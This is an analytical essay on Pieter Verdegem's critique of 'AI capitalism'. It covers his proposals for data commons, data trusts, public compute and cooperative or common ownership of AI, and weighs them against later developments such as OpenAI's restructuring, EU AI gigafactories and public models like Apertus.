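# Pieter Verdegem's proposals for democratic and public-interest AI governance

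## Why Verdegem wants to change who controls AI

Pieter Verdegem is Reader in Technology and Society at the University of Westminster in London, where he studies how ownership and control of digital technology shape society. He came there from Ghent University in Belgium, according to *Dr Pieter Verdegem*, his staff profile at Westminster's Communication and Media Research Institute. In 2025 he won a 12-month British Academy fellowship to work with Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, on how AI affects trust in news, according to the University of Westminster's *Dr Pieter Verdegem awarded Innovation Fellowship from British Academy* (2025).

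Verdegem argues that a few companies decide how AI develops, and that society should share, own and govern the technology collectively. His main texts on the subject are:

- *Digital Capitalism* (2019), an essay on three books about labour and the digital economy
- *AI for Everyone?* (2021), a collection he edited and introduced
- *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022), a journal article and the fullest statement of the argument
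- "Critical AI Studies Meets Critical Political Economy" (2023), a chapter in the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*
- *Understanding Data, Culture and Society* (2025), a textbook that came out in December 2024
- *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities* (2025), an article with Jian Xiao of Zhejiang University

All of this work belongs to critical political economy, the study of how ownership and control of communication systems distribute power, with attention to inequality. Researchers in this tradition ask who makes decisions about a medium and who benefits from them. They draw on Marx but don't limit themselves to Marxism.

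Verdegem takes his preferred remedy from a different literature, on the commons, which are resources that a community holds and governs together instead of leaving them to private owners. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding another animal while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, responded with cases of communities that had maintained meadows and irrigation systems for generations under their own rules. Later writers extended the idea to knowledge and software, and Verdegem extends it to AI.

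### The argument of 2022

In *Dismantling AI capitalism* Verdegem moves from what kind of technology AI is to who ought to own it. As a chain of premises, the reasoning runs:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, keeps improving and enables innovation in many sectors, as electricity did.
2. Building it takes data, experts and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and software that train and run AI models.
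3. Feedback loops and the need for capital concentrate these resources in a few firms.
4. Those firms then decide what AI gets built, and for whom.
5. Ownership and governance must therefore change if society at large is to benefit.

Verdegem uses the term "AI capitalism" for an economy in which a few firms that control data, computing power and expertise build AI for profit. He credits the term to Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, who wrote about AI and capitalism in 2019.

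Economists who study general-purpose technologies usually ask who wins and who loses from them. Verdegem goes further and wants to treat AI as a public utility, because electricity and the internet both became too important for societies to leave entirely to the market. The comparison is suggestive, but wide usefulness alone does not justify a change of ownership. Verdegem also lists the steam engine as a general-purpose technology, and factory owners bought steam engines from competing makers. Public control made sense for electricity because a town has room for only one set of wires, so whoever owned them had a monopoly. His case for AI therefore depends mostly on the claim about concentration.

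Some writers on the left object to calling AI a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, an article in the journal *tripleC*, argues that mainstream accounts that use this label detach AI from the social relations in which companies develop it. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Verdegem, because he uses the label to open a discussion of ownership.

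Verdegem explains concentration mainly through the data feedback loop. When people use a service such as a search engine, their queries and clicks give the company data, which it uses to train models that improve the service. The better service attracts more users, who supply more data. A competitor that arrives late has fewer users and so less data, which makes its product worse. Network effects add to the advantage because a platform is worth more to each user as others join, so people have a reason to choose the biggest one even before its models improve. Verdegem also objects to how companies get the data. Following the sociologist Jathan Sadowski, he describes taking data without meaningful consent or fair payment as extraction.

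AI experts end up at large companies partly because these companies buy the firms that employ them. Verdegem cites the research company CB Insights, which counted 29 AI companies acquired by Apple since 2010, 15 by Google and 13 by Microsoft. He says smaller AI firms aim either to find a profitable niche or to be bought by one of the giants.

Computing power is concentrated because only companies with very large amounts of capital can build the largest data centres. Most universities have fallen behind. Smaller firms rent machines from these companies, which earn income from the infrastructure and control what happens on it. Verdegem takes this last point from the political economist Nick Srnicek, and it matters more than any other in the article for judging how well the argument has held up.

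To show how the leading companies have grown, Verdegem tabulates the stock-market value of eight of them: Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Between April 2010 and April 2021, Microsoft rose about sevenfold, from $270 billion to $1,899 billion, and Amazon rose from $63 billion to $1,749 billion. These figures are indirect evidence about AI, because a share price reflects everything a company sells, and Apple's in those years owed far more to phones than to machine learning. Not all eight grew steadily. Baidu fell from $77 billion in 2015 to $33 billion in 2020, then recovered to $73 billion a year later.

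### Newcomers and their suppliers

Two of today's best-known AI developers are missing from the table. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023. Neither settled for a niche or sold itself to a giant. They could start without a search engine or social network to create a data feedback loop, because language models learn mostly from text that a well-equipped company can collect from the web. Experts can also leave a large laboratory and found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. So the claim that established firms would keep newcomers out by holding the data and the experts looks weaker than it did in 2022.

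The claim about compute has held up better. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and was its main supplier of computing power. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip designer Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues see platform companies consolidating their power over AI through this kind of reliance on cloud infrastructure. DeepSeek depended much less on American cloud companies, but it reported training V3, its December 2024 model, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. AI also depends on more than cloud infrastructure. In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (2025), Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger use the example of ChatGPT to map four connected spheres, from infrastructure through the preparation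 and deployment of AI to electronic waste.

Power in the AI industry did concentrate, as Verdegem described, but his account underestimated Nvidia, which gained a good part of that power. In 2022 he mentioned the company in passing, alongside IBM, Intel and Salesforce, as one trying to establish itself in a growing market. In October 2025 it became the first company to reach a value of $5 trillion.

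Every company depends on suppliers, so if any such dependence counts as concentration, no newcomer could ever be evidence against Verdegem's premise. A fairer test is whether the supplier can influence what the newcomer builds. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with one another, so each should have less leverage than a sole supplier would. DeepSeek was more exposed because the US government could restrict its access to Nvidia's chips, though that power lay with a state at least as much as with a company. On balance, the evidence supports a narrower premise than Verdegem's: few firms can afford to build the most advanced AI, and most of them rely on an even smaller group for compute. It does not support the idea that the same eight firms would stay in charge. If that is right, public investment in compute matters more to his programme than data sharing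 does, though this inference goes beyond what he wrote.

### From market power to decisions

Verdegem's evidence is weakest on how companies' wealth gives them control over decisions about AI. He warns that the dominant companies alone may have the economic power to decide how AI develops and what it is for, but in the 2022 article he doesn't trace any particular decision to that power. His argument would be stronger with an example of a company that, because of who owned it, built something different from what the public wanted.

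Verdegem's other texts add persuasion as a second channel of influence. In *AI for Everyone?* he describes an ideology of AI, a single picture of what the technology is for that serves those who already hold power and makes alternatives hard to imagine. He returned to the hype around AI in his 2023 handbook chapter. Rudolph (2024), in *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023)*, quotes the chapter's remark that AI is now treated as a solution to climate change, pandemics and the energy crisis.

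In their article, Verdegem and Jian Xiao acknowledge that political economy on its own risks reducing everything to economics. They propose combining it with cultural studies, which examines how people interpret, negotiate and resist the systems around them but on its own risks overlooking structural constraints. Their framework covers ownership and control, power relations beyond class, how people talk about AI, ethnographic research, and resistance and alternatives. CAMRI's *Pieter Verdegem publishes new article on critical AI research in Sociology Compass* (2026) presents this combination as a move beyond "either/or approaches". It also slightly qualifies the 2022 argument, because if communities can resist AI or turn it to their own ends, the owners of the infrastructure do not decide everything that happens with it.

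### OpenAI as a case of enclosure

Enclosure is the taking of a shared resource into private control. The word originally referred to the fencing of common land in England. Verdegem writes that in the digital economy, companies that have become dominant restrict access to their data and make it harder for users to switch to a competitor.

His example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to collaborate with others and open its research to the public. By 2022, in his account, corporate investors including Microsoft dominated it. The case doesn't fit his own definition well, because OpenAI had no monopoly when the article appeared in April 2022. ChatGPT, which gave it a mass audience, came out only that November. OpenAI had closed off research it had promised to share, which is closer to the older meaning of enclosure.

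OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of its cloud services. Investors now own ordinary shares instead of claims to a capped profit, which strengthens Verdegem's argument. However, the Foundation kept the right to appoint the board, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run. "Dominated by investors" is therefore too simple a description of the company's legal position. Verdegem's underlying complaint still holds, because neither users nor the wider public gained any say in choosing the board.

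### Three principles and an older doubt

Verdegem wants to replace this with what he calls, in the introduction to *AI for Everyone?*, a "radical democratisation" of AI. He means redistributing power so that no small group of organisations, corporate or governmental, decides how AI develops. He sets out three principles for this, based on the work of the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who judged capitalism by the values of equality, democracy and solidarity.

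Verdegem argues that AI should be accessible to everyone. He draws on Wright's view that equality requires equal access, meaning that people can actually use the technology and benefit from it. Equal opportunity is not enough, since a fair lottery gives everyone the same opportunity but leaves most people with nothing. Verdegem adds a concern for future generations and the environment.

Verdegem also argues that AI should represent everyone. Wright tied democracy to freedom because people who govern themselves must be able to take part in decisions that affect their lives. Verdegem concludes from this that all groups should have a say in which AI systems companies and governments develop, and that these systems should not leave out or discriminate against people of colour and minorities, as technology designed mostly by white middle-class men often has.

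Verdegem bases the demand that AI should benefit everyone on solidarity. He reasons that people can achieve more by cooperating than by competing, and that society should therefore organise AI development so that all its members share the gains.

Of Verdegem's three principles, only representation bears directly on who makes decisions about AI. A company could satisfy the other two, at least for a while, by giving away a good product, and Google has itself used the slogan "Advancing AI for Everyone". But Verdegem does not specify who would sit on which body or how they would vote. Zhu (2022), in *Pieter Verdegem (Ed.), AI for Everyone?*, similarly finds the book as a whole short on theory of AI governance and on the mechanisms of regulation and control.

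Verdegem had worried about how to reach such a society before he wrote down the principles. In *Digital Capitalism* he recalls Rosa Luxemburg's argument that a workers' cooperative has to compete in a capitalist market, and so tends either to become a capitalist firm or to dissolve. He then asks whether workers or governments should lead reform, and cites Bob Jessop and David Harvey, two theorists who expect the state to side with capital. In a 2022 article he partly answers the worry about cooperatives by describing the commons as able to exist alongside capitalism without replacing it. The role of the state is still unresolved, because he asks governments in the same article to pool money for public compute without explaining why states that usually protect a good business climate would pay for an alternative to their most valuable companies.

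## Sharing data, computing power and expertise

Verdegem's practical proposals concern the resources whose concentration he criticises. In the 2022 article, he asks society to hold data in common, governments to invest in computing power, and universities and public IT services to keep more of their experts. He describes each proposal in a few paragraphs, without a budget. Most of the detail comes from writers he cites, whose ideas don't always fit his aims.

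### Data commons

Verdegem takes his definition of a data commons from Francesca Bria, an Italian adviser on digital policy and former chief technology officer of Barcelona. She defines it as a shared resource that citizens can contribute to, access and use for the common good, with few or no intellectual property restrictions. For example, city residents might pool readings from air-quality sensors, which a neighbourhood group could then use to argue for a lower speed limit.

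Bria has also called for a "New Deal on Data". To explain what it could include, Verdegem cites a 2018 report from Decode, a project she led with EU funding to give people control over their data. Its demands are:

- Data projects should be more transparent and accountable, so that people can trust them.
- Individuals should decide how organisations collect and use data about them.
- Society should get more value from data as a common good, while protecting privacy and insisting on fair terms of use.

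Individual control over data can conflict with its common value. If people may withdraw their data at any time, a medical dataset could lose the few patients with a rare disease, whom researchers most need. Verdegem doesn't say which should take priority, but he calls data a collective resource, which suggests that he would not leave everything to individual choice.

Decode ran pilots in Barcelona and Amsterdam. In one, Barcelona residents with noise sensors at home chose which readings to share and with whom. The project used smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, to combine sensitive data while preserving privacy. The media scholar James Steinhoff, writing in Verdegem's 2021 collection, considers the pilots a success. But noise readings are much easier to share than medical records, so the noise pilot is weak evidence about the data people most want to protect.

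### How a data trust would work

Verdegem suggests data trusts as a more practical arrangement, in which a third party controls data on behalf of the people it comes from and allows its use for agreed purposes. He describes only the general principle.

Suppose a company wants hospital records to train a model that detects kidney disease early. Patients who join a data trust hand control of their records to its trustees. The trust's founding document, which patients accept when they join, sets the permitted purposes, perhaps medical research but not insurance pricing. The company applies to the trustees, who compare its plan with that document. They can refuse or attach conditions, such as requiring the company to train the model on the trust's own computers so that no copy of the records leaves. Patients can refuse by not joining or by leaving later. If the trustees agree, a contract sets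 what the patients and the hospital receive in return, such as a fee or free use of the model.

Verdegem uses "data solidarity", an idea from Mercedes Bunz and Photini Vrikki, as a guide to dividing the gains. Under data solidarity, the companies and public bodies involved share both the benefits and the risks of using data, though he offers no formula for dividing them.

Without a data trust, a hospital and a company can agree between themselves how to share patient data. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital group in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned of kidney injury. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2017 that the hospital group had broken the law, partly because it had not properly informed patients. Under a trust, the hospital group would at least have needed approval from trustees with a duty to those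 patients.

Even with a trust, patients who leave after the company has trained its model can't easily undo the effect of their records on it. A trust may also be less democratic than Verdegem implies. He places trusts within the data commons, but Ingrid Schneider, in *Digital sovereignty and governance in the data economy*, distinguishes a commons, which a community manages, from a trust, which a trustee supervises. In the kidney example, the trustees make the decisions once patients have chosen to join.

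It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Fia and van Maanen, in *Through thick and thin*, write that supporters of data commons rely heavily on the idea of community but have paid far less attention to what it means. For kidney records, the community could be the patients, everyone the hospital serves, or everyone who may one day develop the disease. Those groups would want different things from the company. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (2025) proposes benchmarks that would help, including whether a model of data governance strengthens public goods and whether people can contest its decisions. A trust that won free use of the model for hospitals would do well on the first benchmark, but it would fail the second if patients could not challenge or replace the trustees.

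Openness creates a more serious problem for Verdegem. If anyone may use a dataset, the companies with the most computing power can do the most with it, so a commons could supply the firms it was supposed to weaken. *Public AI*, a policy paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, treats this as the main danger of sharing data. It gives the example of Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, whose costs are rising because AI companies' programs keep collecting its pages. The paper proposes opening some datasets to everyone and letting trusted institutions control access to others. Bria's definition leaves room for such limits, but Verdegem doesn't discuss the problem.

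Verdegem's 2025 textbook, *Understanding Data, Culture and Society*, covers subjects such as capitalism, democracy, inequality and work, and ends with a chapter on data justice, activism and resistance. It has no separate chapter on data commons or data trusts. Judging by this outline, the book is more concerned with how people contest power over data than with how to run a trust. The 2022 article remains the main source for these proposals.

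### Public money for compute and experts

Verdegem wants governments to pool money for compute, either nationally or internationally. He notes that universities in the US and the UK used the first supercomputers. Public investment would turn compute into a service that organisations, companies and interest groups could use, so they would depend less on renting it from the largest technology firms. He thought this particularly relevant to quantum computing, but the advances in AI since 2022 have come from conventional chips.

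Verdegem cites Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, to answer the claim that public investment stifles innovation. She argues that governments backed the technologies behind the iPhone, including GPS, the touch screen and the voice assistant Siri. The US National Science Foundation also helped fund the research behind Google's search algorithm.

These examples counter the claim about innovation, but they don't show that public funding leads to public control. Apple and Google built private businesses on publicly funded research, which is close to the outcome Verdegem wants to prevent. GPS supports his case better than the other examples do. The US government paid for the satellites, still runs them and lets anyone use the signal for free, and companies have built many products on it.

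To support expertise, Verdegem proposes giving universities more money for research laboratories, so that fewer of their staff leave for large companies. He would also give public IT services more money to do work themselves instead of outsourcing it. An agency with its own specialists could also judge whether a supplier's model works, although Verdegem doesn't make that point.

It is a stretch to call expertise a commons, because researchers take it with them when a company hires them away, while a database they built stays behind. Public employers also can't compete on pay with companies like Meta, which reportedly offered some individual researchers more than $100 million in 2025. The public can still share the results of researchers' work, such as publications, software and training. Sieker and colleagues suggest that researchers might stay at universities that provide enough computing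 power for work that would otherwise require a corporate laboratory. If so, investment in compute would also help keep expertise in universities.

### Steinhoff's objection

Steinhoff's chapter in Verdegem's collection makes the strongest case against these proposals. He notes that writers who hope to use AI for social ends usually discuss its uses, such as planning an economy or eliminating drudgery, but rarely ask whether anyone could take it over. He borrows this question from Jasper Bernes, who asked it about the logistics industry.

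One obstacle is what Steinhoff calls visibility. AI depends on labour, data, cloud services and energy across the world, and people working in one part of that network can't see the whole. Models are also hard to inspect, and he doubts that handing economic decisions to a system nobody can explain would be much more democratic than leaving them to the market. Free software from large companies helps less than it seems to. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software library for building models, but its specialised chips speed up the work only for people who use compatible software, such as TensorFlow.

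Another obstacle is that AI is "non-modular", meaning that one piece won't work without the others. A community that seized a data centre would still need energy, new chips and a source of data. Steinhoff considers building a separate cloud instead, as the CommonsCloud Alliance has tried to do with computing power and storage that its users share. He finds this feasible but unlikely to match the large companies. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and OpenAI justified its partnership with Microsoft in 2019 by the cost of keeping up.

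Data is also difficult to share democratically, because companies gather it through services that monitor their users, and a democratic society might not want to do the same. Models also become less accurate when people's behaviour changes, as some did during the pandemic, so a society that reorganised its economy might have to retrain many of them. Steinhoff makes an exception for data commons, and sees the Decode pilots as a concrete, if modest, sign that people could reorganise part of the system.

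Much of this concerns seizing the existing industry, which Verdegem doesn't propose. His commons can exist alongside capitalism, so he needs a workable alternative supplier. AI has also become more modular since 2021, because developers who publish a trained model's parameters let others run and adapt it on their own machines. Sieker and colleagues report that people shared more than 500 versions of DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025. The objection about cost is harder to answer, since somebody must still pay to train the next model.

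### How public compute compares with private

Governments have started to invest, but on a much smaller scale than companies. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In the US, the National AI Research Resource gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on services that companies contribute. A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion for it over six years, and the National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024. The resource is spread across many machines, so its size can't be compared directly with that of a single private data centre.

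The EU's plans are larger. It already has JUPITER in Germany, one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU and participating countries buy such machines through EuroHPC JU, which in July 2026 invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that companies would lead. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful current AI site.

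The table gives computing power in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The figure for Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, is a forecast from *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | about 5,400 | running |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | running |
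| Medium EU gigafactory | at least 25,000, later 75,000 | planned |
| Large EU gigafactory | at least 40,000, later 100,000 | planned |
| Largest private site, June 2025 | 300,000 | running |
| Colossus 2, US | 1.4 million | forecast for 2026 |

The EU plans four medium sites and three large ones. If all seven were built to their full minimum size, they would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents, less than half the forecast for Colossus 2 alone. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, less than the 1,037 megawatts of the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

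The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The gigafactories should start running within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If the trend continues, the private record will be about eight times higher by then.

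The gigafactories would not be public in Verdegem's sense either. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and member states will promise to buy computing time instead of paying for construction. The EU limits its commitment to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match that. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, and a further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Private partners must finance the sites upfront, and large cloud companies may become major early customers, so the project could strengthen the firms Europe wants to depend on less. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) points out that the chips will also still be American.

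In October the organisers extended the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. But even governments that support public compute have struggled to fund it on time. In November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until February 2027 so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit money.

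### Whether public AI needs to match the frontier

Sieker and colleagues conclude that public bodies should not race commercial laboratories. Their framework divides AI into layers of compute, data and models. It covers many of the same topics as Verdegem's proposals, in more detail.

They want governments to work out who needs computing power, and how much, before building it. Projects that publish their models, code and training data should get access, and so should universities. Verdegem would open public compute to companies and interest groups too, but he sets no conditions and doesn't say who comes first when demand exceeds supply. Sieker and colleagues also accept that most public compute will involve private partners, because few governments can afford to build it alone.

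The two proposals are closest on data. Both would have communities and trusted institutions govern it, although Sieker and colleagues say more about preventing companies from taking the value. Tarkowski, in *A data pathway to building public AI*, applies the idea to the EU's planned Data Labs, which would bring together data from different sources for its AI Factories. He argues that the labs should adopt data commons methods so that the extra data serves the public.

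Verdegem's list leaves out one layer, the models themselves. He wrote before ChatGPT, when it was less obvious that a single trained model could serve as a base for thousands of products. Sieker and colleagues want governments to support at least one "capstone model" that is permanently open, democratically governed and at or near the frontier. They also want smaller models for particular languages and fields. The capstone proposal is in tension with their advice not to race, since staying near the frontier means keeping up with companies that spend far more. They acknowledge that such a model could quickly become obsolete.

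They treat expertise as a supporting measure rather than a layer, but call it one of the most strategic investments a government can make. A small country with good developers can adapt open models to local needs without training a large one itself.

Sieker and colleagues also rank projects on six levels of "publicness". The lowest level covers components that a company shares, such as Meta's PyTorch software. The highest covers systems with public data, models and compute, such as Alia, a Spanish language model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The ranking helps show what a project lacks. A gigafactory could have ample compute and still rank below Alia, because companies would control most of what happens on it.

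Switzerland's Apertus would also rank near the top. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on a public supercomputer with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, fewer than Isambard-AI has. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites that had opted out of AI data collection. Anyone can download the model, inspect how the team made it and use it commercially. It performed about as well as other fully open models of its size but well below the best commercial ones. Public institutions can therefore build a complete model with the compute they have, though not a leading one, which partly answers Steinhoff's objection.

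How much that matters depends partly on price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs €1 million to run today would cost about €77,000 to run one year from now, at the same quality. A public body that waits can offer for very little what only the richest companies could offer shortly before.

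The estimate covers the cost of using models, not the cost of training them, and much of the fall comes from research at the companies whose power Verdegem wants to reduce. A government that relies on this fall gets cheap AI but little say in what companies develop next. Cheap AI would still be enough for many public services. A hospital that translates letters for patients needs a model that translates well, and it loses nothing if a company has a better one. But that model may not be enough to protect the hospital's computers, because attackers may be using the newest models.

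## Collective ownership and democratic control

In the 2022 article, Verdegem sees a "solid case" for public and collective ownership of the technologies that produce AI, so that communities have more control over how developers make AI and how the public benefits from it.

### The argument against break-up

Governments could instead use competition law to split up the largest technology companies. Verdegem thinks this might be counter-productive, because the power of social media platforms comes from connecting everyone. If a regulator divided Facebook's users between two companies that didn't exchange messages, people would lose contact with many of their friends. Common ownership would keep the network whole and change who controls it. Verdegem takes this idea from Vasilis Kostakis and Michel Bauwens, who write about commons-based economies.

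The argument has a weakness even for networks. After the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984, Americans could still call one another, because the new companies had to connect their lines. A regulator could similarly require social networks to exchange messages with one another.

The network-effects argument against break-ups is weaker still for AI models. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract gets much the same answer whether a thousand or a billion other people use it. Data from more users may still improve later models, but Verdegem distinguishes this feedback loop from network effects. A break-up also needn't divide a model's users. For example, a regulator could separate Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory. Users would keep the same chatbot, and other developers who rent Google's computers would no longer depend on a competitor.

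Cost would be a better argument against splitting AI developers. If one laboratory became two, each would have to pay for its own training runs to build models of similar ability. That might justify a single laboratory under common ownership, though Verdegem doesn't make this argument. Whoever ran it would have enormous power, so its governance would matter at least as much as its legal ownership.

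### Who would own AI, and who would decide

Verdegem writes of public, collective and common ownership without explaining how they differ. He also draws on two kinds of cooperative. The main options are:

- **State ownership:** a government owns the model or the company, and ministers or their appointees run it.
- **Common ownership:** a community holds the model together and makes the rules for its use.
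- **Platform cooperative:** the people who work through an online service, or use it, own it and usually have one vote each.
- **Multi-stakeholder cooperative:** representatives of several groups, such as workers, users and funders, govern the organisation.

Verdegem adds the idea of AI as a "communal utility", which comes from Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff. A communal utility would supply everyone, as an electricity company does, but workers and communities would also help decide which work to automate. This goes further than the public utility proposed in Verdegem's 2023 chapter. In *Is Another AI Possible?*, Rahman (2025) summarises that earlier proposal as sharing AI's benefits more equally and making AI more transparent, democratic and accountable.

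Suppose a publicly owned model can assess claims for disability benefits, and the agency is deciding whether to replace its caseworkers with the model. Verdegem doesn't discuss such a case. The table applies the general features of each form to this example.

| Form | Who would decide | Who might have too little say |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The responsible minister, who answers to parliament | Caseworkers and claimants, who are a small share of voters |
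| Common ownership | The community that holds the model, perhaps in an assembly | Anyone the community doesn't count as a member |
| Platform cooperative of caseworkers | Caseworkers, with one vote each | Claimants and taxpayers |
| Multi-stakeholder cooperative | Representatives of caseworkers, claimants and the government | Any group that the others can outvote |

The multi-stakeholder cooperative comes closest to a communal utility, but its decisions would depend on its voting rules. Suppose caseworkers, claimants and the government each have four seats on a board of 12. If a simple majority is enough, claimants who want faster decisions could side with the government and replace the caseworkers with the model. If every group has a veto, the caseworkers could keep their jobs even if the model would serve claimants better. Verdegem provides no voting rules or constitution, so nobody can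 tell which outcome his proposal would produce.

Owning the model might not be enough either. A cooperative could refuse to let the agency use its model, but the government could then buy one from a company. To control what society automates, workers and claimants would also need power over the agency.

The book chapter *The political economy of AI* argues for democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure so that AI's objectives match the welfare of society. Its reasoning applies whoever owns the model. An AI system maximises a single measurable objective, but people have different objectives, so the system creates winners and losers. For example, a benefits model designed to minimise fraud will refuse some honest claimants, while one designed to avoid wrongful refusals will pay some dishonest ones, so somebody has to choose between these errors.

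### An earlier and firmer version

Verdegem also leaves open how much of capitalism the commons would replace. In the 2022 article he reports that some theorists expect the commons to transform or replace capitalism, while others hope only to limit its excesses. His commons can coexist with capitalism, but he doesn't say which goal he prefers. The choice matters for an AI cooperative. If it operates alongside companies, it has to compete with them for staff and customers, which is the problem Luxemburg saw. If the commons are to replace those companies, someone needs to explain how.

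Verdegem took a firmer position nine years earlier in *Towards a Participatory, Co-operative and Sustainable Information Society?* (Verdegem and Fuchs, 2013), which examined Swedish and EU policy documents on information technology. The paper found that Swedish plans from the 1990s treated technology as the force that shapes society. Later plans added aims such as democracy and equality, but did not address whether these conflicted with economic growth. Verdegem and Fuchs wanted a society whose members run their social systems collectively, for the benefit of present and future generations. They wrote that it "must necessarily be non-capitalistic", and that people should own the commons collectively because they produce them together.

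The article cites rising inequality in Sweden to show that growth and equality conflict. The richest fifth of Swedes had 3.1 times the income of the poorest fifth in 1999 and 3.7 times in 2009. These figures don't show that technology policy caused the change, or that only a non-capitalist society could reverse it. The article's firm position on capitalism may also owe more to Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media theorist, than to Verdegem, since it cites Fuchs's earlier work for that position.

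In their 2013 article, Verdegem and Fuchs argue that people can participate only if they have the resources, technology and skills to run things themselves. They point out that people in poverty are likely to have little time for politics. By that standard, a seat on the benefits board would be of little use to a claimant who couldn't afford to attend, so the cooperative would have to pay and train its representatives.

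### The London workshops

Verdegem has tried out participation on a small scale. *Participatory action research in critical data studies* describes four workshops that Medrado and Verdegem held with 20 people in London in June and July 2022. Eleven participants were undergraduates, five were postgraduates, two worked in technology and two were human rights activists. The 11 women and nine men were aged 20 to 43 and came from 13 countries.

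The method came from participatory action research, particularly the work of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda. Researchers in this tradition treat participants as partners who help produce knowledge, and they openly side with oppressed people. Freire wanted people to become conscious of their oppression and act against it, and he opposed teaching that treats students as blank sheets for the teacher to fill. Fals Borda rejected the separation of thinking from feeling and doing. Andrea Medrado and Verdegem wanted to learn what the method could offer a mostly middle-class group in a rich country.

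The first workshop included stories about AI's invisible workers in the Global South, and participants agreed to document their own days with AI. Two weeks later, they discussed the texts, videos and illustrations they had made. One student had turned to a chatbot when he couldn't pay the deposit on his room, and it hadn't helped. Another said that online ordering systems rejected his family's address in an Italian village, and asked whether this made him a citizen "of a lesser value". The conversation moved from annoying recommendations to more serious harms, such as predictive policing that targets people of colour.

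At the third workshop the participants listed problems, including the dominance of white men in AI and the lack of information about what large companies want. At the fourth they split into two groups, and each designed a response:

- One group proposed a reality show in which people spend a week with someone else's phone or tablet. They would follow the recommendations it gives, imagine the owner's life and look for signs of discrimination.
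- The other proposed "Have you also heard?", a platform that would help social media services point users to different views on the same issue.

Neither idea would change who owns AI or makes decisions about it, even though the group had talked about concentrated power. A technology worker came closest to the question of ownership when he doubted that dialogue was possible while companies made so much more money from polarisation.

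Medrado and Verdegem also asked whether people should accept the rise of AI even if it excluded much of the world's population. Almost all the participants answered that AI was inevitable and that society should make the best of it. One student called including everyone "simply too idealistic". The researchers acknowledge that this acceptance may not be consistent with their method. It fits Verdegem's claim that the ideology of AI makes alternatives hard to imagine, but the participants may have judged their own influence realistically. Their answer suggests that they weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Their concern about global inequality is weaker evidence of their own views, because the researchers had raised the subject on the first day.

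Medrado and Verdegem admit that they couldn't keep the agenda as open as the method requires, partly because their university's grant was meant to produce measurable impact. They didn't examine whether the two proposals were feasible, and the workshops took place before ChatGPT came out. A group of 20 people, 16 of them students, can show that people without technical training can discuss AI and invent responses to it, but not what the wider public wants. It also can't show how a cooperative would settle a real conflict, since the participants had no jobs or benefits at stake and no developer had promised to act on their ideas.

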